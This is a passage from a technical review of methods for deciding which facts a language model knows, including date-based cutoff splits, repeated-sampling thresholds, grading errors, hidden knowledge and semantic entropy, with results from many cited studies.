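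| gpt-oss-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | January 2024 | 0.36, 0.14 | 12.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4's second break is close to its reported cutoff, but gpt-oss-120B's break comes about ten months before the date OpenAI gives. An evaluator who relied on OpenAI's date would treat questions from those ten months as candidates for the known group, although the model answers few of them. Asking gpt-oss-120B for its cutoff would not help, since it gives September 2021.

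Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early break like Claude Sonnet 4's may mark the end of a first stage of training, with more limited updates afterwards. But in their full results, at least 13 of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same month. A change in web text that they all use could explain the shared date, or the questions could be harder from then on. Grok-4's scores stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, however, so the later questions were not too hard for every model.

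### Before the cutoff does not mean known

A model's training data may mention an event only once or twice, or not at all, and the model may not recall even a frequently reported fact. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how many events from before their training cutoffs models know. The questions come from TiEBe, a collection of questions about notable events, each with a date. One group covers January 2020 to April 2024, before the reported cutoffs of all five models they tested on it. Another covers November 2024 to April 2026, after those cutoffs. Lai and Huang asked each question once at temperature 0, with no supporting text, and told the models to abstain if they did not know.

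| Model | Correct before the cutoff, of 1,825 | Share | Correct after the cutoff, of 1,802 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,422 | 78% | 4.6% |
| o4-mini | 1,139 | 62% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,091 | 60% | 4.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 959 | 53% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 749 | 41% | 1.3% |

These models rarely know the answers to questions from after the training cutoff, but they also don't know the answers to many earlier ones. If an evaluator labelled every pre-cutoff question as known, 59% of those labels would be wrong for DeepSeek-V3 and 22% for GPT-5.1.

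Lai and Huang's main experiment also suggests that labels based on each model's own answers reflect real differences in what it knows. They gave the models a passage supporting a false answer and told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 33.1% of the questions from before the cutoff that it had answered correctly by itself, 76.4% of those it had missed, and 92.0% of questions from after the cutoff. The gap between the last two figures may mean that GPT-5.1 partly knew about some earlier events that it failed to name. It could also reflect differences in topic and difficulty, since the two periods have different questions.

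### After the cutoff does not mean unknown

The values in the right-hand column of the table are low but not zero. Some of the correct answers concern facts older than the event that prompted the question. For example, one question dated April 2026 is about which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Other correct answers concern things people could know in advance. o4-mini correctly gave October 14, 2025 as the date Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, which Microsoft had announced long before. It also answered correctly that the Boko Haram insurgency would have lasted 17 years by April 2026, which anyone can calculate from its start date.

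Publication dates can also mislead. A paper published in a journal in 2023 may have been online since 2022, which matters for PUQA. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) builds a test from biomedical papers that first appeared between July and September 2026, dating each by its earliest appearance on a preprint server or a journal's website. This check removed 95 candidates.

Training may also continue past the reported cutoff. After pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, developers train a model further on instructions, conversations and tasks. Li, Karim and Gensbigler warn that this post-training may expose the model to material from after the published cutoff. A developer's own document can also give two dates. According to Lai and Huang, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a knowledge cutoff of October 2024 but states that public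 training data extends through November. Their post-cutoff questions start in November 2024.

Guessing is a larger problem for some kinds of question. Pęzik and colleagues cite a US Open semi-final between Aryna Sabalenka and Jessica Pegula, where a model that names either player has an even chance of being right. In their tests, a further-trained version of Mistral Small received full marks on 20 of 252 questions (7.9%) from after its cutoff. They attribute these scores to lucky guesses and grading errors. For instance, a reply that George Foreman is still alive might earn a high score on a question about the date of his death.

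The answers to scientific questions can be far easier to predict. Li, Karim and Gensbigler gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 papers that appeared after its cutoff. It said it did not know 85% of the findings. Yet for papers that found an effect, it correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance 83% of the time, and 81% of the time when it had said it did not know the finding. It matched only 16% of the findings of no effect, because it usually predicted an effect. Most of the papers reported one, so a model with general biomedical knowledge could do well by predicting the obvious effect.

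GPT-6 Sol's replies may have been consistent, since a person can predict a result without having read about it. But a correct answer to a question like this is weak evidence that the model has learned the fact. The low accuracy on *FutureBench*'s later questions suggests that questions about names and exact dates are better tests than questions with only a few possible answers.

### Declining questions because of their date

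Many questions about recent events contain a date. One example in *LLMLagBench* is a question about who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. If a developer trains a model to decline questions about anything after a certain month, the model could identify the questions labelled unknown from the date alone, without using any information about which facts it has learned.

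*FutureBench*'s figures show how badly labels based only on dates could distort a score. A model with DeepSeek-V3's knowledge that answered every question from before the cutoff and declined every question from after it would get a perfect score, although 1,076 of its answers would be wrong. As with SelfAware's fixed labels, a model with the same knowledge that declined exactly the questions it couldn't answer would score worse, because 1,076 of its abstentions would count as over-abstention.

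Models differ greatly in how often they decline recent questions. Pęzik and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o abstained on 99% of questions dated after their last break, while Gemma 3 4B abstained on 13%. These figures alone cannot show whether the first two models have better self-knowledge or stricter training about dates.

Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions from before February 2023 and 46.8% of those from between then and December 2024, while its mean score fell from 1.25 to 0.93. If every abstention scored zero, its average on the questions it attempted was 1.75 in both periods (1.25/0.713 and 0.93/0.532), so the extra abstentions can account for the whole fall. Perhaps the model had learned less about the second period and declined the questions it could not answer. But it may have known just as much and been more reluctant to answer questions about recent events,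 in which case the first break does not mark a loss of knowledge. An evaluator would have to make the model answer every question to find out which is true.

gpt-oss-120B seems unlikely to decline questions by a simple rule based on its self-reported cutoff of September 2021, because it declined only 5.9% of questions about events up to September 2023. It attempted about two thirds of questions about later events, with an average score of roughly 0.3 out of 2, so it often failed to abstain when it should have.

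Leaving dates out of the questions, as PUQA does, removes the most obvious cue, but it can create a different problem when a question presupposes a recent event. If an actor died after a model's training data ends, a question about when the actor died seems, based on that data, to have a false premise. It is safer to compare known and unknown questions from the same period. The pre-cutoff half of *FutureBench* has plenty of both for every model that Lai and Huang tested on it, and a rule about recent dates would not separate the known questions from the unknown ones.

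### Telling a model to ignore what it learned later

Researchers who test forecasting have tried prompts that tell a model to use only knowledge available before a chosen date, such as January 1, 2023. If a model could do this, they could test it on any later event that has already happened, instead of waiting for new ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether instructing models to ignore later knowledge works. They took 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and asked nine models for the probability of each event. Of these, 201 had been settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.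 If the instruction worked, the models should do no better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. Human forecasters did only slightly better on the earlier questions, with average Brier scores of 0.232 on those and 0.243 on the later ones, so difficulty alone does not explain the models' much larger gap. Two models examined quarter by quarter also each did worse from their own cutoff onwards, the kind of drop that researchers elsewhere use as evidence of contamination.

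Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. Models trained specifically for reasoning had a larger remaining gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067), although 98.8% of their written reasoning did not refer to later information. In one of the more blatant cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to use nothing from after the start of 2023, gave a 100% probability that a new country would join NATO that year and cited the parliamentary votes that made it possible.

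The wording and position of the instruction matter too. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models leaked less later knowledge when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009". The instruction worked better before the question than after it. More capable models were no more reliable. Ding and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5 models to check whether a proposed answer used information from after a given date, which reduced leakage by about 42 percentage points in one and 38 in the other.

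That training is useful for forecasting and historical research, but it would not produce the unknown questions that a test of self-knowledge needs. A model that withholds a fact because of its date still has the fact. If it answers "I don't know", it is following an instruction, so the answer doesn't show whether it can detect a real gap in its knowledge.

### Date labels expire

Newer models may know the answers to questions that were post-cutoff for older ones. PUQA's papers are from 2023, well within the period that current training data covers. *FutureBench*'s post-cutoff questions end in April 2026, but Li, Karim and Gensbigler list developer-provided cutoffs of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. So all 1,802 questions were already pre-cutoff for both models when Lai and Huang released the set in November 2026.

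Comparing several models makes the shortage worse, because questions meant to be unknown to all of them must come from after the latest cutoff. The eight models in *BioStudyBench* have reported cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026. The oldest model could not have learned about events in those nine months from its reported training data, but they are unusable because the newest model may know them. Li, Karim and Gensbigler started with 404,019 records from a three-month window and ended with 25 tasks, although most of the exclusions concerned whether an agent could repeat the analysis. They expect their date split to expire once models' reported cutoffs pass September 2026, and plan to build new sets from later papers with the same procedure.

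Lai and Huang recommend keeping the old questions, adding new ones, and reporting results separately for each group. Replacing the questions would change both the period they cover and their difficulty, so a difference between two models' scores could come from the questions instead of the models. They also recommend labeling the questions by asking each model every question again, without supporting text, in each of its configurations. The date is then used only to find questions that a model is likely to miss, and the label is based on the model's own answer. Lai and Huang use a single answer per question to limit the number of queries when re-testing, which makes the labels more susceptible to lucky guesses and chance errors than repeated sampling would.

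## Splitting questions by sampling the model's own answers

Repeated sampling labels a question as known or unknown to a model based on many answers instead of one. An evaluator asks the model the same question n times and grades each answer against an answer key. If c answers are correct, the sampled accuracy is c/n. The evaluator labels questions with accuracy above a chosen threshold as known and those below it as unknown. The method requires an answer key because repeated sampling alone shows only whether the model's answers are consistent.

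### Four categories of knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues designed a detailed version of this method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), for their 2024 experiments on PaLM 2-S. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so every prompt began with four solved examples of the same type of question. Because the choice of examples affected the answers, the researchers used ten different sets. With each set they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question. A question's category depends on the ten greedy answers or, if all of those are wrong, on the 160 sampled ones.

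| Category | Greedy answers correct | Sampled answers correct | Test questions | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 | Any number | 2,464 | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | Any number | 2,699 | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | None | At least 1 of 160 | 1,856 | 14.1% |
| Unknown | None | None | 3,462 | 1.8% |

To check the categories, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,142 other questions, which shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, and then measured its accuracy on each category (last column). Accuracy fell steeply from one category to the next, so the three grades of "known" do differ.

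The check is better evidence that the labels are stable than that the model lacks the unknown facts. If PaLM 2-S had stored a fact but could not produce it, the fine-tuned model would probably have failed to produce it too, and that failure would have counted as support for the label.

When the researchers used fewer than ten sets of examples, the fine-tuned model got more of the "unknown" questions right, so the smaller number of prompts had missed facts that the model could recall. They also tried labelling a question unknown when the model gave the reference answer a low P(True). For the same share of questions labelled unknown, accuracy on those questions after fine-tuning was much higher than with SliCK, which suggests that P(True) was worse at identifying what the model didn't know. They describe this comparison as preliminary, and all of these results come from one model.

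### One question, several labels

Other researchers use fewer answers and different thresholds. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question at temperature 1 and counted a question as known if more than half were correct. Few questions in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, met that threshold, so they sometimes lowered it to a quarter. They needed no threshold to train a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones went into the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown.

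*BEHONEST* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for honesty, counted a question as known if the model's greedy answer was correct. If it wasn't, the question still counted as known if more than a quarter of 20 samples drawn at temperature 0.7 were correct. Aijaz and colleagues drew eight samples at temperature 0.7 and labelled a fact known if at least 75% were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise.

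Suppose a model's greedy answer to a question is wrong, but about 40% of its sampled answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues' usual rule would classify the question as not known (12 right answers out of 30), Chern and colleagues' rule would classify it as known (8 out of 20), and Aijaz and colleagues' rule would classify it as weak (3 out of 8). SliCK would classify it as WeaklyKnown, which is part of the known group, even if only one of the 160 sampled answers were right.

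The best rule depends on what the labels are for. A strict threshold is better for finding questions the model should answer with confidence, and a lax one for finding questions it has almost no chance of answering. Neither helps much with the questions in between, because it is hard to say whether a model that is right two times in five should answer or abstain. An evaluator can leave these questions out, but that makes the test easier. For example, the probes that reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95 in Aijaz and colleagues' experiments only had to separate known facts from those with no correct answer in eight sampled answers.

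Temperature can also change a question's label. To sample at temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second is correct. At temperature 1, the model will be right 30% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the model will be right 0.09/0.46, or about 20%, of the time. A 25% threshold would therefore label the question differently at the two temperatures.

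Papers also differ in how they score abstentions. Calderon and colleagues compute accuracy only over replies that are clearly correct or incorrect, which excludes abstentions. Aijaz and colleagues count an "I don't know" as not correct. If a model gave one right answer and abstained seven times, its accuracy would be 100% by the first method and 12.5% by the second. Abstentions are rare in Calderon and colleagues' data, where fewer than 5% of replies are unattempted, only partly correct or otherwise ungradable. The choice of method could matter more for a model that often abstains, which is the kind of model a test of self-knowledge is meant to examine.

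Chern and colleagues' rule has a further weakness, because it uses the greedy answer both to label the question and to test the model. A correct greedy answer makes the question known, so the model can never answer an "unknown" question correctly. GPT-4o abstained on only 5 of the 2,145 questions labelled unknown. Its "self-knowledge rate", the share of all 4,579 questions that it either answered correctly or rightly declined, was 50.9%, barely above its plain accuracy of 50.8%. Using separate answers for labelling and testing would avoid this overlap.

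### How much chance affects a label

Even with a fixed rule, the label depends partly on which answers the model gives in the sample. Suppose each answer to a question is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of exactly c correct answers out of n is C(n, c) p<sup>c</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−c</sup>, where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c answers from n. Under the eight-sample rule, a fact is labeled unknown if zero or one answer is correct, weak if two to five are, and known if six or more are. A fact that the model gets right 10% of the time therefore has a 0.9<sup>8</sup> + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.81, chance of being labeled unknown.

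The table gives the chance of each label for five values of p. The last column assumes the greedy answer was wrong, so the second stage of Chern and colleagues' method determines the label.

| Chance that one answer is correct | 8 samples: unknown | 8 samples: weak | 8 samples: known | 30 samples, over 50%: known | 20 samples, over 25%: known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
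| 25% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Labels are less reliable the closer p is to a threshold. Drawing more samples narrows the range of p where labels are unreliable but doesn't eliminate it. With 30 samples and a threshold of 50%, a fact that the model gets right half the time still counts as known in 43% of runs. The choice of threshold can affect the label more than chance does. The same fact has a 14% chance of counting as known under the eight-sample rule and a 98% chance under the 20-sample rule.

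Aijaz and colleagues measured how often labels change in practice. They took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia, and a separate language model wrote one Arabic and one English question for each. Five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, answered every question eight times. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were labeled unknown, depending on the model and language, and most facts unknown to one model were also unknown to the others.

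They then drew eight new answers from one model, Gemma-4-12B, for 5,004 of the facts. The second round gave the same label to 98.9% of the unknown facts, 93.3% of the known ones and 59.6% of the weak ones. Only one of 1,814 unknown facts became known. The figure for weak facts is consistent with many of them being close to a threshold, since a fact that the model gets right exactly 25% of the time has a 63% chance of a weak label in any given round. The second round used the same prompt, answer key and grading program as the first, so it could not reveal errors that these cause every time.

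Because unknown labels are so stable, an evaluator may need fewer than eight answers to identify unknown facts. Aijaz and colleagues randomly picked one of the eight answers to each question and flagged the fact as unknown if that answer was wrong. Of the flagged facts, 91–97% were also labelled unknown when all eight answers were used. A single answer was much worse at distinguishing known facts from weak ones. Among the facts that were not unknown, it produced the same label as the full set only 57–79% of the time, while four answers did so 88–94% of the time. They therefore suggest asking every question once and drawing more samples only where the first answer is right. For Gemma-4-12B, they estimate that this would cut the computing time from about 39 hours to 7 on a machine with eight processors.

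These figures are somewhat inflated, because the single answer is one of the eight that determined the label, and the four answers are half of them. The 91–97% also depends on how common unknown facts are. Flagging every fact as unknown would be right 71–88% of the time. If 71% of facts are unknown to a model, 91% of flags are correct, and a single answer flags 99% of the unknown facts, it must also flag about 24% of the others. At those rates, only about 80% of flags would be correct in a set with equal numbers of unknown facts and others.

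### Prompts, reasoning and grading

More samples reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of something that biases every answer the same way, such as the prompt. Calderon and colleagues found that models have more trouble when a question about a fact is reversed. A model might correctly say that Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name the band that played its first concert there. The reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognize answers they had failed to produce. An evaluator who asks in only one direction could label a fact unknown even though the model easily recalls it in the other.

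Reasoning before answering usually raises the number of known facts. When Aijaz and colleagues turned on reasoning in Gemma-4-12B, the share of known facts rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. But in their main comparison, each model ran in its default mode, so gpt-oss-120B and Qwen3.6-35B reasoned first and the other three did not. Any difference between the two groups may therefore be partly due to the mode rather than to what the models have learned.

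Turning reasoning on also creates missing data, because a model can use up its token limit before it answers. Aijaz and colleagues excluded a question if fewer than half of its eight samples were usable, which removed 7–8% of the questions for Gemma-4-12B. They reran 6,000 of these with a higher limit. The model hit the limit again on about half, while 45% turned out to be unknown and 1.3% known. The excluded questions are thus mostly hard ones, so leaving them out makes a model appear to know a larger share of the facts than it does.

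Even a model that reasons by default may recall more facts with a different prompt. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. It concluded that the models do not produce their best reasoning for recall without that instruction.

Grading errors affect labels in a similar way. If the key lacks the form of a name that the model uses, the grading program will reject all eight correct answers, and the fact will look clearly unknown. This is why adding alternative names to the key made such a difference in Aijaz and colleagues' pilot. For the full study, they took alternative names from Wikipedia's links and redirects, and used a language model to write names for answers that these didn't cover.

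Other language models then regraded at least 1,000 answers from each of four models, judging by meaning instead of matching text. When the regraded answers were weighted to reflect the whole set, the two methods disagreed on 4.6% of answers for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.8% for Gemma-4-12B, 10.8% for Qwen3.6-35B and 13.4% for gpt-oss-120B. In most disagreements, text matching had rejected an answer that the judging model accepted.

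Grading errors of a few per cent matter a lot when correct answers are rare. Text matching accepted about 10% of Gemma-4-12B's answers. The judge would have accepted another 4.5% of all answers and rejected 1.3% that had passed, so text matching missed about a third of the answers that the judge considered correct. Text matching's error rate is also nearly three times as high for gpt-oss-120B as for Llama-3.1-8B, so using it to compare how many facts the two models know is risky.

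For SliCK, Gekhman and colleagues accepted only answers that matched the answer key exactly. They read 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the right answer, and 4 were either more specific or less specific than the key.

### Lucky guesses

Repeated sampling can make a lucky guess look like a known fact. A model that is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and answers with a random number in that range will be right about 75% of the time. The question then has a 68% chance of being labeled known under the eight-sample rule, and a 99.7% chance under Kadavath and colleagues' rule, which uses more samples. The extra samples make the wrong label more likely because they measure the guess's success rate more precisely.

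A rule that requires only one correct answer can count lucky guesses as knowledge, even when each guess is unlikely to be right. If each of SliCK's 160 sampled answers had an independent 1% chance of being right, the question would count as known with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>160</sup>, or 0.80. In the SliCK training data, only 5% of the questions that ask which country something is in are Unknown, compared with 53% of those that ask where someone was born. Lucky guesses may help explain this difference, because there are far fewer countries than towns to guess from, though PaLM 2-S may also know more about countries.

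An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing questions with many plausible answers and by requiring more than one correct reply before counting a fact as known. However, the second measure also labels as unknown some facts that the model recalls only occasionally.

### Facts a model holds but does not produce

A model may fail to give the right answer often enough because it never learned the fact or because it learned the fact but could not recall it. The unknown label does not distinguish between these cases. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts of the second kind, which they call hidden knowledge.

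"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measures knowledge by ranking correct and incorrect candidate answers to each question, using scores computed from the model. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as the probability of generating the answer or P(True). An internal score can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if K is clearly higher with an internal score than with any external one.

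One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Two candidate answers were correct, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four were incorrect, including "BMW", which made eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the probability of generating each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, and P(True) ranked five. A probe trained on the model's activations for other questions and answers ranked all eight correctly, although the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01.

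The full test used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. The probe gave a higher K than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1, and for 56% of the questions none was correct. They then added the right answer to the list of candidates. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. That share falls to 7.2% if the model must also have given the right answer a probability below 1%. Sampled accuracy is zero on these questions, so no threshold on it could identify the facts as known.

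Luck could explain some of these cases. The Volvo question had only four wrong candidates, so a random ordering would put the right answer first a fifth of the time. The probe might also respond to general plausibility, such as by preferring a spouse of the same nationality. But its training examples of correct answers were all greedy answers, so if it had only learned to favour answers the model was likely to give, it would have ranked the missing answers low. The larger gap in K across whole lists of candidates is harder to explain by luck.

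Reasoning can bring out facts that a model otherwise fails to give. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models on two sets of questions, with reasoning on and off. They drew up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this count for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. More varied guessing could also raise the count, but it would not explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash's average accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% to about 28% on one set and from 45.7% to about 57% on the other.

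Nor did the gain come mainly from breaking hard questions into steps, since simple questions benefited about as much as complex ones. The researchers found two other causes:

- Extra computation helped even when the text was meaningless. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and its accuracy rose to 26.2% on the first set and 55.4% on the second.
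- Related facts helped the model find the answer. Without reasoning, it named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. When the researchers gave it a list of facts from its own reasoning, which included the first nine kings but not the answer, it named the tenth correctly.

The second process can also lead a model to a wrong answer. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Differences in question difficulty explain part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained between answers to the same question.

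Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that the problem extends to much larger models. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not reliably recall without it. In the most capable models, rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled.

Aijaz and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about their own rare facts, arguing that unknown labels reflect "missing knowledge, not failed extraction". They have two main pieces of evidence. First, for 91–98% of the facts labelled unknown, none of the eight samples contained the right answer. Second, their probes could identify unknown facts from a model's activations before it answered.

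Neither observation rules out hidden knowledge. An unknown label already means that at most one of the eight answers was correct, and *Inside-Out* describes facts that models failed to produce in 1,000 attempts. Aijaz and colleagues' probes take only the question as input and predict whether the model will answer it correctly. They could succeed just as well if the activations showed that the model had stored a fact but couldn't retrieve it. The probe in *Inside-Out* also takes a proposed answer as input, so it can be used to test whether the model internally favours the right one.

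Aijaz and colleagues also looked for unknown facts that a model had stated correctly while expressing doubt, and found that these made up at most 0.21% of the unknowns. That check can't detect cases where a model replies "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. Llama-3.1-8B expressed doubt in at least one of its eight replies for 51.5% of its Arabic unknowns, compared with 5.0% of its English ones, so it may have known some of the facts it didn't state. Requiring the model to guess would show how many of them it knew.

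The disagreement about reasoning is smaller than the papers' wording suggests. Aijaz and colleagues write that reasoning adds little recall, while *Thinking to Recall* describes a substantial expansion. But with reasoning on, Gemma-4-12B's average accuracy on Aijaz and colleagues' facts rose from 8.5% to 11.9% in Arabic and from 12.0% to 15.0% in English. These relative gains of 40% and 25% are close to the gains of about 35% and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The absolute gains are smaller because Gemma-4-12B knows few of the facts to begin with.

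The two sides also tested different models and different facts. GPT-5 may well have stored nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues took from Wikipedia, and a model with 8 billion parameters may well never have learned most of the details of Arab culture in Aijaz and colleagues' set. Aijaz and colleagues kept the Wikipedia sentence behind each fact, so someone could test this by giving the models the text before the answer and checking whether they can complete it.

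Aijaz and colleagues say that the distinction makes no practical difference, because the model fails to give the answer either way. That is reasonable for predicting whether a model will answer correctly under fixed conditions, but less so if the conditions change between labelling and testing. For example, if an evaluator labels questions with reasoning off and then asks the model, with reasoning on, whether it knows the answers, a truthful "yes" could count as a mistake.

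## Using agreement among answers when there is no answer key

Sampled accuracy requires a list of correct answers, which an evaluator may not have, for example when the questions come from users. The alternative is to measure consistency, which is the extent to which the model's repeated answers to the same question agree, whether or not they are right. A model that knows a fact should keep repeating it, while a model that is guessing will probably give different answers, so disagreement is a sign that the model doesn't know.

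Disagreement among a model's answers is much better evidence that it doesn't know the answer than agreement is that it does. If a question has only one right answer, sampled accuracy can't be higher than the share of the most common answer. When ten answers are split evenly among five different people, at most two are right. When all ten name the same person, sampled accuracy could be 100% or zero.

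### Grouping answers by meaning

The simplest measure of consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer. It works well when the answers are single letters or numbers. Sentences are harder, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy to deal with this, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. It has three steps:

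1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other. A second model, GPT-3.5, judged this. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Compute the entropy, −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers in group i.

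If nine of ten answers have the same meaning, the entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.33. If the ten answers are spread evenly over five meanings, the entropy is −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2, or 1.61.

| How ten answers divide into groups | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20% | 1.61 |

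The simpler measure, the share of the most common answer, is the same in the third and fourth rows, but entropy distinguishes a model that switches between two answers from one that often produces a new one. This version of entropy needs only the text of the answers. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each group by the probabilities of its tokens, and performed about as well.

Across six models and five sets of questions, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True).

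The grouping step can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers said 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The program put these in different groups, which made the model seem unsure. *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) shows mathematically that the pattern of such errors affects how quickly the estimate improves with more samples, even when the evaluator knows how often the judge makes each error.

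Ten samples can also miss a less common answer. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, all ten samples will match the first answer in about 35% of runs (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and the entropy will be zero. Abstentions also need separate treatment, because ten replies of "I don't know" mean the same thing and would look like perfect knowledge.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

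Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, as it may be after learning a common misconception from its training data.

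*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a condition under which any answer that appears more than half the time must be right. The condition is that no wrong answer takes more than half of the probability the model gives to all wrong answers together, because then no wrong answer can appear more than half the time. On questions where the model's most common answer was wrong, this condition usually failed, as that answer typically took between two thirds and three quarters of the probability of all wrong answers.

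*Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Fang and Tang, 2025) classifies the questions a model gets wrong by how far its answers agree. Fang and Tang asked each model 3,000 questions, taking one greedy answer and six sampled answers to each. When none of the seven was correct, they called the question an "unconfident unknown" if the answers all differed, a "may confident unknown" if some matched, and a "confident unknown" if all were the same. More accurate models had fewer questions in the first two categories but more confident unknowns. Some confident unknowns may be grading errors, because Fang and Tang required an exact match with the answer key.

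Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared answers by meaning. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. The team sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes repetition more likely than sampling at temperature 1.

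Misconceptions are particularly hard to detect this way. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. In a small audit of two other models, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three extra samples for each answer. All three samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

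A second model may catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But models from different companies can also share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports an exploratory check on multiple-choice questions in which smaller GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than chance would explain.

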